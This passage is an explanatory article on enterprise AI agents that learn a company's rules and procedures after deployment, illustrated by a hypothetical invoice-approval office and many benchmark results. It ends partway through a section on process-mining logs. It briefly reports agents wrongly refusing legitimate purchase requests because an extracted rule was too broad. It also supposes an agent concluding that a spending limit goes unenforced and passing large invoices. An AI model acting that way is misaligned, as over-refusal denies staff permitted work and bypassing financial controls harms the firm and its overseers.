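# How AI agents set themselves up in a company: learning information, preferences and procedures without manual configuration

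## What is a self-onboarding agent, and how does it differ from a scripted bot?

A self-onboarding agent is an AI system that a company deploys with little manual setup and that learns on the job where records are kept, which rules apply, how staff carry out tasks and how they like the results to look. The term comes from personnel management, where onboarding means a new employee's first weeks. Most workplace software needs a person to configure it in advance by writing rules or filling in settings. A self-onboarding agent does some of this work itself after deployment by reading documents and records, watching how people work, asking them questions and attempting tasks.

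"Agent" here means a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that works towards a goal in repeated steps. At each step the model produces text, some of which is a request to use a software tool, for instance to search a mailbox or change a record. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the request, returns the result to the model and decides when the task is over. This makes an agent harder to repair than ordinary software. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people who build coding agents, points out that when such a system misbehaves there may be no faulty line of code to fix. The trouble can lie in the model, the harness, a tool or the way they interact.

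### One invoice, three systems

A hypothetical accounts office handles 40 invoices a day. Invoices over £5,000 need a second approval. One supplier, a haulage firm, is exempt by custom, but the exemption isn't written down and only one clerk knows about it. This morning the firm sent an invoice for £6,200.

Suppose the office uses a scripted bot, software that follows steps and rules a person fixed in advance. In offices the usual form is robotic process automation (RPA), in which the bot works through the same screens as a clerk, clicking buttons and copying fields. A specialist has mapped the task and programmed the bot to open the message, copy the total, compare it with 5,000 and send anything larger to the supervisor's queue. So the haulier's invoice goes to the supervisor, who signs it needlessly unless the clerk who knows the custom takes it out of the queue by hand. If the finance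 director lowers the limit to £3,000, a £4,000 invoice still gets through on one signature until somebody edits the number in the bot's script, which the specialist knows where to find.

Setting up such a bot can be slow and expensive. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan et al., 2024) describes a large company that automated a single invoice workflow with RPA, based on an interview with its head of revenue operations. The vendor's contract cost $150,000 and outside consultants another $100,000. Integration took the equivalent of three full-time staff, and the bot took more than twelve months to go live. It was then 60% accurate, and needed six months of repairs to reach 95%. Five people working with the bot eventually did work that had taken 20, but the company kept two full-time staff on monitoring and declined to automate anything else this way. This is one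 manager's account, in a paper that proposes a replacement for RPA, so the setup may well have been slower and more expensive than most.

A script that already works can outperform an agent, though. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built both an RPA bot and a language-model agent to fetch breast-scan reports from a laboratory's web portal, and ran each twice, a week apart, on the same 69 patients. The bot made the right decision about which reports to collect 98.9% of the time and the agent 96.5%. The bot took 16 seconds per patient and the agent took 207. Each report cost 3 cents with the bot and 19 cents with the agent.

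At 40 invoices a day, those figures suggest that the agent would cost about six dollars a day more to run than the bot, which is little compared with a $250,000 setup. This is a rough estimate because the tasks differ. The agent would also make about seven mistakes in a working week, against the bot's two, and at the company that Wornow and colleagues describe, a wrongly processed invoice cost tens of thousands of dollars. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap model, and a stronger one would probably narrow the gap. The portal's interface was also stable, so the trial left out the case where an agent has most to offer, when the page changes and the script breaks.

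The agent in that trial was a configured agent, meaning that people chose its instructions, tools and sources of knowledge before deployment. Schulz and colleagues had laid out its task in nine steps. In the accounts office, somebody would write a prompt, the standing text that the model receives with each task, and include a sentence about the £5,000 limit. They would also connect the agent to the mailbox and the accounting package and pick the policy documents it may consult. The agent could then handle an invoice in an unfamiliar layout, or a total that appears in the email but not in the attachment. It would still send the haulier's £6,200 invoice to the supervisor, because whoever wrote the prompt had never heard of the custom. When the limit changes, somebody has to remember that the prompt mentions it and rewrite the sentence, though they don't need to be a programmer.

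A self-onboarding agent starts with only an account, access to the mailbox and the ledger, a statement of the job and someone to ask. It reads the written policy and finds the £5,000 limit. It then goes through last year's invoices and finds, say, eleven from the haulier above the limit, each with a single approval. The agent cannot tell why from the records alone. The haulier may be exempt, or a clerk may have been careless each time. It is also possible that nobody enforces the limit, and an agent that concluded this would start passing large invoices from every supplier. The agent can find out in a minute by asking the right clerk, though a careful firm would want the supervisor to confirm any exemption from a financial control. If the haulier is exempt, the agent can write itself a note and pass this morning's invoice on one approval.

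Now the limit drops to £3,000. If the agent looks up the limit in the accounting package every time it handles an invoice, a practice called runtime discovery, it applies the new figure to the next invoice unaided. If it relies on a note it wrote in its first week, it does no better than the scripted bot, and arguably worse, because quite possibly nobody in the office knows the note exists. A year of old invoices also still reflects the old limit.

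### Where the learning is kept

An agent may pick up facts, rules, procedures, people's preferences or new tools, such as a small script for reading one supplier's odd spreadsheets. These can be stored in several places, and the location largely determines who can find and correct them.

| Place | What it holds | In the accounts office | How a person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes that the agent writes and reads again in later sessions | "Haulier: one approval is enough, the clerk confirmed it" | Edit or delete the note |
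| Prompt or context file | Standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of its work | The approval policy; the supervisor's wish to get all queries in one message | Rewrite the text |
| Skill | A written procedure, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task calls for it | How to match an invoice to a purchase order | Rewrite the procedure and test it |
| Code and settings | Rules that the company's software applies by itself | The approval limit in the accounting package | Change the setting or the program |
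| Model weights | The numbers that training fixes, and with them the model's general abilities | Reading an invoice in any layout | Train the model further |

Much of this material begins as a trace, the step-by-step record of what an agent or a person did on one task. A trace of the clerk handling the haulier's invoice shows which buttons the clerk pressed but not why. A person or a model has to turn the trace into a note or a skill before it helps much with the next invoice.

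Most systems don't change the model's weights. When a seller or researcher writes that an agent "learned" a company's approval policy, the model is usually the same one its developer shipped, and the harness now gives it different text. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review from April 2026, treats memory, skills and the harness as parts outside the model, and summarizes the field's path as "From Weights to Context to Harness". This approach appeals to companies because people can read a note, correct it, or delete it when it no longer applies, which they can't do with a weight inside a model.

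Storing what an agent learns as text also has weaknesses. The model can ignore a payment limit written in its prompt, whereas a limit set in the accounting package stops the payment. Lyu and colleagues surveyed builders of agents, and 81% rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits below the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls and requiring a person's authorisation. The effect of the same text can also change over time. Builders described a problem that Lyu and colleagues call "change nothing, change everything", in which a model provider's update could change how an agent planned and used its tools even though the team had altered nothing.

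Scripted, configured and self-onboarding systems overlap. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established RPA and workflow platforms now include blocks that call a language-model agent, which a person sets up in a separate builder area. The agent might draft a reply to a customer or route a message to the right employee, within a process that is otherwise a fixed script. Schulz and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a language model in effect produced a scripted bot, by writing code once to collect data from a web page, after which the code ran without the model. A configured agent that keeps notes has begun to onboard itself, and even the most independent agent needs a person to give it an account. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of a product's setup a person supplied and which the agent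 acquired later than to ask which of the three types it is.

### What the sellers promise

Two products from early 2026 show how vendors present the idea. In *Introducing OpenAI Frontier*, OpenAI (2026) announced a platform for building and running agents in large companies, and modelled its pitch on how firms take on employees. OpenAI says Frontier gives agents "shared context, onboarding, hands-on learning with feedback, and clear permissions and boundaries". Shared context means the platform connects a firm's data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications, so that every agent uses the same information about the business. The agents build memories from past interactions, and evaluation tools show managers and agents which behaviour is working. Each agent has its own identity, with explicit permissions.

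These are the seller's claims. The announcement reports results from customers, including a hardware maker whose engineers now find the cause of a failed test in minutes instead of about four hours. But it gives no figures for onboarding, such as how long an agent took to learn a firm's rules or how many it got right.

The announcement also shows that people do much of the work. OpenAI pairs its own Forward Deployed Engineers with the customer's teams. At the launch, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told reporters that companies lacked a simple way to use agents "without the need to rework everything", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents*. A spokesperson was more guarded in TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises*, saying that Frontier was not yet a generally available packaged product and that the engineers would probably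 have to do custom work to connect it to each customer's systems.

Three months later the company put much more money behind that bespoke work. In *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company*, OpenAI (2026) announced a business with more than $4 billion of initial investment and, through the purchase of the consulting firm Tomoro, about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. They were to work inside client firms, connect models to each client's data, tools and controls, and "redesign organizational infrastructure and critical workflows" around AI. That sounds a lot like reworking everything, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea of an agent that sets itself up. Agents may still learn on the job, since engineers could connect the systems and leave the agent to learn the customs of the office.

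The startup Kuse makes a bolder claim for its agent, Junior. The press release *Junior Debuts as the First AI Employee for Any Role* (2026) says that after six months Junior will understand a company in a way it could not on its first day, "because it was there for every decision", without anyone having to update a knowledge base. Junior has its own email address, Slack profile and calendar, much as some of Microsoft's agents have their own accounts. It also joins video calls and uses a monitoring loop to scan for unread mentions, new emails and overdue tasks. In the accounts office, Junior could learn about the haulier by being in the channel when somebody mentioned it. The release offers anecdotes from inside Kuse but no measurements, and this method would miss any custom that nobody discusses.

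Early customers describe a more laborious process. The Star's *Meet the new AI coworker who won't stop snitching to your boss* (2026), a Bloomberg report from April, said Junior cost $2,000 a month and had 26 paying customers. Kuse was selective about adding more, partly because it lacked computing power and partly because each customer needed close support with implementation. The head of OPTI, a Japanese tax technology company, treated Junior like a new employee, with careful onboarding, limited access, and supervision until trust had grown. At Bota, a ten-person startup, a human had to approve every action Junior took. According to Financial Express, Kuse acknowledges that customers need time in the first week to onboard and train the agent.

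### How companies build agents now

LangChain, a firm that makes tools for building agents, surveyed more than 1,300 professionals for its *State of Agent Engineering* report, and 57% of respondents had agents in production. The best evidence on how such agents get their instructions comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that were running agents for real users and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot phase.

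People wrote most of the instructions. Of the 53 respondents who answered about prompts, 34% wrote theirs entirely by hand and another 45% drafted them by hand with a language model's help. Only 9% used a prompt optimiser, a program that automatically searches for better wording. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used existing models without further training. Sixteen of the 20 set the sequence of work in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and has freedom only within each stage.

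People stayed involved once the agents were running. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Only 31 respondents answered a question about evaluation, and 74% of them relied on people to check the output. The teams chose these constraints deliberately, because reliability was their main worry and a short, fixed workflow is easier to control. They avoided retraining models for a similar reason, since a tuned model needs costly retraining whenever the provider releases a new version.

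By the definitions used here, the typical deployed agent of 2025 was a configured agent with little autonomy. The sample is small and comes largely from the researchers' own networks and from events for agent builders, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry. But people who attend such events are probably ahead of the ordinary firm, which suggests that ordinary firms do even more of the work by hand.

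The step counts are probably the most outdated. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that its coding agent, Claude Code, was working on its own for longer stretches. Coding is well suited to autonomous work because the agent can see immediately whether a program passes its tests, whereas an accounts office may not learn of a wrong payment until the supplier calls.

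Manual configuration does not appear to have gone away. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. Teams still started with an existing model and a prompt, and trained the model further only when cheaper methods fell short. They reviewed, tested and kept version histories of their prompts, skills and context files, as they would for program code. Coding agents now do some of the typing, since 18 of the 20 interviewees used them in their daily work, but people still decided what the instructions should achieve. All of these practitioners build agents for software engineering, and 15 of the interviewees worked at large technology companies, so practices in an accounts office may differ.

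None of these figures measures how much an agent learned by itself after deployment. In the interviews, builders described the same limit as in the haulier's exemption. Agents could retrieve what somebody had written down, but teams often hadn't written down the reasons behind a design or the conventions everyone followed. One engineer said he had to ask a colleague why a piece of code looked the way it did, "but the model has no way to ask". People usually wrote the missing knowledge into skills and project rules, which 84% of the surveyed builders rated effective. Some teams had started to reconstruct it from old traces instead.

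## How does an agent find out how a company's systems work?

A language model's training covers the manuals for most popular business software, including how an accounting package generally handles an invoice, but not how a particular company has set its package up. Each company adds its own business rules, which are stored rules that make one change trigger others. For example, changing an invoice's status to "approved" might release the payment at one company, but open a request for a second approval and put the payment on hold at another company that runs the same package. An agent that has learned what approval does at the first company will be wrong about the second, and it may get the same success message from both systems.

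Real systems contain many of these rules. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built on a developer's copy of ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use to run IT support and other internal services. The copy has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are longer automated processes. One logged operation set off 88 recorded changes across four tables.

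They give an example involving staff equipment. One workflow lowers the security clearance of anyone who holds more than three items, and another takes back items that a person's clearance no longer covers. An agent assigns a user two items that the user is cleared to hold. The first assignment takes the user past three items, so the clearance drops and the user no longer qualifies for equipment the agent has just assigned. The software reports success both times, so nothing alerts the agent to the problem.

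Gupta and colleagues call this "dynamics blindness". They tested four leading models of late 2025 on 50 multi-step tasks. When the models saw only the replies from their tools, they finished the job without breaking a constraint 2% to 8% of the time. When they could also see the audit log, the system's record of every field that changes, they did so 14% to 30% of the time. Newer models would probably do better in both conditions, but even a more capable model can only learn a firm's private rules by reading them or seeing their effects.

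### What the agent has to predict

The problem has a compact mathematical form:

P(next state | state, action, configuration), or P(s′ | s, a, c)

The state *s* is the contents of all the records before the agent acts. The action *a* is the change the agent makes, such as setting one invoice to "approved". The configuration *c* is everything this firm has set up on its copy of the software: business rules, workflows, approval policies and access rights. The next state *s′* is the contents of the records afterwards, including every change the rules made in response. *P* is the probability of that outcome. For most business rules it is close to 0 or 1, but some outcomes depend on timing, such as which of two background jobs finishes first.

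A model that doesn't know *c* can only average over the configurations it has met:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(c | s, a) × P(s′ | s, a, c), summed over all configurations c

Suppose that 70% of the firms in a model's training data pay an invoice once it is approved and 30% ask for a second signature. The model will then predict payment with a probability of 0.7, even at a firm where approval never releases a payment. More data of the same kind would only make its estimate of the average more precise.

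An agent can learn the rules that govern a company's systems in three ways. A person can put the rules in its prompt, as with a configured agent, but that person has to know which of several thousand rules matter for the task. Developers can train the model on records of past changes so that it learns the patterns, but its knowledge then stays as it was at the time of training. The third way is runtime discovery, in which the agent reads the rules from the live system when it needs them.

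Discovery in the accounts office might begin when the agent is about to approve the haulier's £6,200 invoice, assuming the package enforces the approval limit through business rules.

1. It looks up the rules attached to the invoice table. One says that when an invoice's status becomes "approved" and the total exceeds the approval limit, the software changes the status to "awaiting second approval" and creates a task for the supervisor.
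2. It reads the current limit, £5,000, and the invoice itself, and concludes that the rule will apply.
3. A new task may trigger rules of its own, so it checks the task table. A second rule there puts the payment on hold.
4. It looks up what the codes mean, since the software may store "on hold" as the number 3.
5. It writes down the changes it expects, each with a table, a field, an old value and a new value, and only then decides whether to go ahead.

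None of these steps reveals the haulier's exemption, because nobody ever put that in the software.

### How well discovery works

Researchers at ServiceNow and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, released a test of this called CascadeBench in May 2026. A language model generates a fictional line of business, such as vendor procurement, with up to ten tables of records and chains of three to seven business rules. Programs check the rules, install them on a live ServiceNow system and perform the action that starts the chain. The audit log records which fields changed, and a second log traces each change to the rule that caused it. Because the businesses are fictional, no model can have memorised them.

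The agent must predict the changes. Its score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and actual changes, which is the number of changes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, the agent might predict that an approval will alter an invoice's status, approver and payment date, when it actually alters the status, the approver, a hold flag and a history note. Two fields appear on both lists and five appear on at least one, so the score is 2/5, or 40 on a scale of 100. Missed changes and false alarms both lower the score. A looser version gives credit for naming the right table and field, and a strict version also requires the right new value.

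The discovery agent's only tool sends queries to the live system, and the agent can use it up to 15 times before answering.

| Model | No rules | Runtime discovery | Rules supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 32.1 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4 | 31.2 | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | 32.0 | 40.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 | 38.2 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, further trained | 9.7 | 28.8 | 40.5 |
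| Qwen-3.5-27B, further trained | 10.6 | 21.5 | 50.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B, further trained | 12.2 | 12.5 | 41.3 |

The four frontier models' scores roughly tripled when they could look up the rules. This closed about two-thirds of the gap between their scores with no rules and their scores when given every relevant rule.

The last three rows are smaller, open models that the researchers had trained on records of past changes. With the rules in its prompt, Gemma scored 91.6 on test cases from the kinds of worlds it had trained on. Its score fell to about 41 on CascadeBench's new worlds, no better than frontier models without the extra training. It also gained almost nothing from discovery, probably because models of this size use the query tool unreliably. Training does seem to have made Qwen-3.5 better at applying rules it is given. Its score rose from 40.4 to 50.9 with the rules supplied, the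 best result in the table.

The researchers sort changes into three tiers of difficulty. In the first, the change follows from the definition of the table, as when every new invoice starts as a draft. Models without any rules scored 56 to 58 on these. In the second, the change results from a chain of business rules, as when an approval task puts a payment on hold. The same models scored 0 to 4 here, and discovery raised their scores to between 62 and 65, about level with having the rules supplied. The third tier depends on how the platform executes its rules. The test covers one such case, in which two rules write different values to the same field and their order determines which value remains. Under the strict version of the score, models scored 47 to 55 with discovery and 56 to 60 with supplied rules. The scores with discovery and with supplied rules are higher in this analysis than in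 the table, probably because it leaves out timestamps, record identifiers and other internal bookkeeping. Without the bookkeeping, discovery nearly matches supplied rules overall, which suggests that much of what it missed would not matter to an accounts office.

Even a model with every relevant rule in its prompt gets a lot wrong. In one of the researchers' two worked examples, marking an invoice as fully matched set off six rules and 44 changes. The model predicted 22 changes, of which 15 were right, for an overlap of 29% (15 of the 51 changes that were predicted or occurred). It predicted three-quarters of the changes from the first two rules but 11% of those from the later ones. It tended to assume that a rule would affect one record when the rule looped through many. It also missed the creation of the payment record, probably the change an accounts office cares about most.

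To discover the rules, an agent also needs permission to read them. If access controls hide them, the agent has to guess, and it scores about 10. This is a serious restriction because firms have good reasons to limit what a new account can see. CascadeBench also covers only ServiceNow, and other platforms may store their rules in forms that are harder to query. The gains were smaller on *World of Workflows*, where most of the rules ship with the platform. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 40 to 45 when predicting a single action, and from 11 to 20 by the fifth action in a series. Models have probably seen those standard rules in public documentation, so they have less to discover.

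### Look it up again, or keep notes?

An agent that rereads the rules for every question repeats a lot of work. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that keeps notes on the rules instead. The agent changes a field in a live ServiceNow system, observes what else changes, and writes down the rule it infers, such as "when an approval is rejected, its sequence becomes 99". It can also read the rule definitions while it experiments. Afterwards it answers questions from its notes alone.

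Across three models, the note-keeping agent's predictions scored an average of 81.8 for overlap with the actual changes, against 74.0 for an agent that looked the rules up each time. Both agents predicted about the same share of the actual changes, but the note-keeping agent predicted fewer changes that never happened. Its savings on each question made up for the experiments after 45 to 86 questions, which an office with 40 invoices a day would reach within a few days. The advantage may be somewhat smaller, since it fell from 7 points to 4.8 in repeated runs on one of the models. The system also had only 25 rules. An agent could not learn 4,000 rules by experiment, and most firms would not want it experimenting on their live accounts.

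Mishra and colleagues then changed the rules without telling the agent. When they altered or added a rule, all three models found the change and updated their notes, but when they switched a rule off, none of the models removed it. The models kept the note at full confidence even though they had tested the relevant fields, seen no effect and read a list of active rules that no longer included it. A new or changed rule produces a value that the agent has to explain, but a deleted rule produces none, and the agent's procedure had no step for comparing what it expected with what it saw. After the deletion, an agent that discarded its notes and started again did better on every model than one that kept them.

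In the accounts office, this agent would probably notice a new £3,000 limit while experimenting. If the firm abolished second approvals altogether, the agent might go on predicting them indefinitely. A sensible fix would be to keep the notes and regularly check each one against the live list of rules, though Mishra and colleagues did not test this.

### Searching the company's documents

Much of what governs a company's work is in policies, emails and chat, or isn't written down. To find the written part, an agent needs a search tool that covers the whole company. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to a question and the model answers from them.

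Company documents are harder to search than the web. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) generated about 500,000 documents for an imaginary technology firm, including 275,000 Slack messages, 120,000 emails and only 5,000 official wiki pages. They deliberately misfiled some documents and added near-copies with altered facts. They also measured how similar each document was in meaning to its ten nearest neighbours, using a standard score in which 1 means identical. The average was 0.83 both for the imaginary firm and for real files from Onyx, the software company behind the benchmark, compared with 0.69 for a collection of web pages. A search for the approval limit is therefore likely to bring up a dozen documents that all look right.

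Letting the model search more than once helps. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) gave a model tools to search, open a document, look for a phrase inside it and search again. The model answered 92% of questions correctly on FinanceBench, a benchmark on public companies' filings, within two points of its score when given the right passages directly. In the paper's tests, switching from a single search to repeated searches mattered more than any other part of the design. However, published filings are much tidier than an office's chat history and seldom contradict one another.

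Current models struggle when records contradict each other. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 workplace projects in which colleagues share figures, spot errors and issue corrections, while the old versions stay on file. The same thing would happen in the accounts office if the finance director changed a figure from £5,000 to £3,000 by email and nobody updated the written policy. The best of ten models, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the ten records that a search program ranked highest. It correctly answered 36.3% of questions where sources disagreed and 32.5% of questions about what a value had been at an earlier time. With 50 records, it reached 55.2% and 56.1%. Some of the errors therefore occurred because the search had missed the correction, but even with 50 records the model got nearly half of these questions wrong. The models could not search again, so an agent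 that can might do better.

Extra records also made some models perform worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly recognised 87.4% of unanswerable questions when it had ten records and 74.7% when it had 50, presumably because a larger set is more likely to contain something that looks like an answer. In the haulier's case, the correct finding is that there is no written exemption, and an agent that accepts a plausible document as the answer will miss it.

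*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the haulier's case. The researchers work at Eon, which generates imaginary companies for testing agents, and they wrote eight questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In one, the sales database lists timing as the reason a customer dropped a purchase, but on a recorded call the customer blames an outage. The agents could search the sales database, support tickets, call transcripts, chat and files, with generous limits on how long they searched. Six models each ran in two harnesses and tried every question three times.

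The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, got 18 of its 24 attempts right. It never failed on the four questions where somebody had stated the missing fact on a call. On two other questions, nobody had stated the fact, and the agent had to choose between records that looked alike. For example, a customer had received several renewal offers, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. All the agents together got one of 72 attempts at these two questions right. The four strongest agents made fewer tool calls on them than on any other questions, and never declined to answer. They apparently found a plausible record and stopped, without noticing that they had to choose.

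The results come from a single imaginary company, and Gruenbaum and colleagues did not measure how well a person would do. But they suggest that a strong agent would find the haulier's exemption if the clerk had once mentioned it in a recorded meeting. If the only evidence were eleven invoices with one approval each, most agents would probably apply the written policy without asking.

### Automatically built maps of business terms

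Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest giving agents a written store of the facts that employees pick up in their first weeks. Several software companies now sell a similar product called an "ontology", which lists a firm's terms, what they mean and which data to trust for each. People used to write ontologies by hand. Genie Ontology, which the data platform company Databricks launched in June 2026, builds much of its content automatically.

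According to Databricks' *Genie Ontology* documentation, the system extracts short statements from a firm's dashboards, database queries and existing agents. For example, a statement might specify that a lead counts as "qualified" only after a demo, or that a particular finance agent handles revenue questions. The system can also draw on business-reporting tools such as Power BI. ITPro's *Databricks launches AI co-worker, Genie One* reports that the assistant built on it connects to more than 50 workplace applications and data systems. Unlike ordinary search, the system works out which sources to trust before anyone asks a question.

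The system gives each statement an authority score. *Introducing Genie One, Genie Agents, and Genie Ontology* (Sundell, Wong and Georis) compares the method to PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more than one from an obscure page. The score depends on where a definition came from, who wrote it, how often people rely on it, how closely it ties to data the firm has certified, and how recent it is. When statements conflict, the system generally uses the one with more authority, and definitions that a person has written and approved outrank those the system inferred. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, the system may ask the user. People can't edit an inferred statement directly, so to correct one they have to fix the source or write an official definition that overrides it.

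This should work well for terms that many people use. It is less certain to work when a rule has just changed, because a new £3,000 limit scores well on freshness but the old policy has been used for years, and Databricks does not document how much each signal counts. A custom that only one clerk knows would have hardly any authority, even if the clerk wrote it down. That may be the right result for an exemption from a financial control, at least until a supervisor confirms it.

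The evidence that such maps improve answers is thin. Sundell and colleagues report that Genie answered 84.5% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 52.4% for the best general-purpose coding agent. Databricks ran this test itself, on 28 questions, and did not name the competitors. It compared Genie with other products, not with a version of Genie without the ontology, so the gap could come from any part of the system. Nobody outside Databricks appears to have published a test of the system.

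In *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) describe a larger experiment on maps that people supply. They ran 1,800 trials in five industry settings with three models, with and without a map of the industry's roles, terms and measures. The map made the agents significantly better at using the right business measures, and helped about twice as much in Vietnamese settings as in English-language ones. Tuan and Sanyal conclude that a map helps most with subjects that the model's training covered least. If so, it should help even more with a firm's private vocabulary, which no model has seen. But they ran the experiment on the platform that their paper presents, and the results show the value of a correct map. A map built automatically may contain mistakes, which the agent would then repeat with confidence.

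Databricks itself advises customers to define the critical terms by hand and let the system infer the rest. In the accounts office, a person would write down the approval limit and any confirmed exemption, and the agent would work out which cost code the haulier's fuel surcharge belongs under.

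## How does an agent learn a procedure nobody wrote for it?

To process an invoice, an agent needs to know the procedure as well as the £5,000 limit. The procedure covers the order of the steps, the checks to make, when to stop and ask, and how to tell when the job is done. A person could write this down as a skill. Otherwise, the agent can learn it from company documents, recordings of people doing the task, business software's logs of past cases, or traces of its own successful runs.

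Researchers were already trying this in 2024. ECLAIR, which Wornow and colleagues proposed as a replacement for RPA, used a model that can read images to write out a procedure from a recording of an employee's screen. *Agent Workflow Memory*, by Wang, Mao and colleagues, extracted recurring routines from an agent's own traces and replaced the details of each case with placeholders. Systems from 2026 work similarly, but their designers have put more effort into checking the resulting procedures.

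### Company documents

Documents are good at stating rules and the reasons for them, but the rules for one procedure are often spread across several documents. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that doesn't match its purchase order. A standard procedure might accept price differences below €250 from preferred suppliers, while a separate procurement policy requires a compliance review for every difference on medical equipment, whatever the amount. An agent that finds only the first document will approve invoices that should have gone to compliance review.

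The researchers work at SAP Signavio, which makes software for analysing business processes. Their system uses a language model to break documents into "process atoms", each of which holds a single rule. An atom has a name, a link to the source and a three-part text that states where the rule applies, what action it requires and why. In one example, the rule applies to all purchase requests throughout the company. It requires rejecting any request without a cost centre (the code for the department that pays), so that all spending can be traced to a department.

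A program called the Global Curator checks each new atom against the stored ones for duplicates and conflicts. An employee who knows the subject then accepts, edits or rejects the proposed changes. When an agent starts a task, it describes the case and receives the atoms that apply. If the firm cuts the €250 tolerance to €100, somebody changes one atom and every agent gets the new figure.

To test the idea, the researchers wrote nine PDFs for a fictional company, five about procurement and four about other matters, and embedded 11 purchasing rules in them. An agent received ten requests from employees who wanted to buy something, and had to either create a correct purchase request or refuse. The researchers ran each request four times. Without any documents, both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right decision 30% of the time. With ordinary RAG, which supplied the five passages most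 similar to the request, GPT-4.1 scored 70% and Claude 80%. With process atoms, they scored 88% and 95%.

RAG failed when a rule applied to everything. One employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost centre. The finance policy requires one but doesn't mention notebooks, so the search missed the policy and the RAG agent created the request. The agent with atoms mostly erred by refusing legitimate requests, because the extraction had given one atom too broad a scope.

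This is a small test, and with Sonnet the advantage over RAG is only six runs out of 40. The RAG agent also searched only once, and would probably have done better with the repeated searches that Suresh and colleagues tested. Kirchdorfer and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, giving the model all nine documents, because it would not scale to a large company, but it might work well in a small accounts office.

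A better extraction method would not help with the haulier, because its exemption isn't in any of the documents. The agent would learn the documented procedure completely and in order, but that procedure would still be wrong for the haulier.

### Recordings of people at work

A recording of the clerk would at least show the haulier's invoice going through on one approval. In 2026, several companies began selling agents that can learn from such recordings. According to Times of AI, OpenAI released a feature for this in June for Codex, its agent for coding and computer work. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* explains that users record themselves performing a task, such as filing an expense report, and get a skill that they can read and edit. The feature ran only on macOS and was not available at first in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Enterprise DNA's *"Teach it once,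 agent replays forever" is becoming standard onboarding* reports that Anthropic added a similar feature to its office agent, Claude Cowork, in late July, and that Microsoft released a recorder that also captures what the user says.

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these products. The nearest thing is a customer story in OpenAI's *How AI-native companies turn workflows into operating capability* (2026). Basis, which builds agents for accounting firms, demonstrated its onboarding process once and turned it into a skill. First-day onboarding now takes 30 minutes instead of two hours. Much of the time saved could come from an agent installing software in the background, which a hand-written skill might have achieved too.

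The best evidence for the general approach comes from *Work2Skill* (2026), which built its own recorder and collected 350 demonstrations, most a minute or two long. The recorder saves video, clicks and keystrokes. Where it can, it also saves the labels that applications provide for screen readers, so that a click at certain coordinates can be identified as a click on a button called "Submit". An agent then writes the skill and goes back to the recording whenever its draft leaves something unclear.

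On 64 office and everyday tasks, GPT-5.5 fully completed 23% without a skill and 48% with one. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 42% to 50%. People had demonstrated these same tasks, so the researchers also tested versions with different details, such as a new destination, date and seat preference in a flight booking. On these, GPT-5.5 improved from 38% to 47% and Opus from 45% to 55%. The skills therefore still helped when the details changed, although each was used in the application where a person had demonstrated it. On 286 more general computer tasks, the gains were 1 to 8 percentage points across four models.

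The results depend heavily on how the demonstrations are converted into guidance. When the researchers left out the still images, the screen-reader labels or the keystrokes, GPT-5.5 lost more than half of its 25-point gain. Guidance produced from the same demonstrations by an earlier method lowered Opus's success rate from 42% to 34%. The researchers had also discarded any recording in which the person failed or skipped a key step. An office that records its staff would have to do this screening itself, and would first need to settle what rights staff have over the recordings.

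Better recording equipment can't fix another weakness of demonstrations. *Record and Replay*, a guide for Codex users, points out that a recording captures one path through a task, whereas "if this, do that" is easier to express in writing. A silent recording of the clerk approving the haulier's invoice doesn't show why it was approved, but the clerk can give the model the reason by mentioning the exemption aloud while recording.

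### Logs of past cases

Most business software records who did what to which invoice, and when. Process mining is the analysis of these event logs to reconstruct how work really proceeds, which may differ from the manual. Part of the office's log might look like this:

| Supplier | Total | Steps in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stationer | £310 | Received, matched to order, approved by clerk, paid |
| Furniture maker | £7,400 | Received, matched to order, approved by clerk, approved by supervisor, paid |
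| Haulier | £5,900 | Received, matched to order, approved by clerk, paid |

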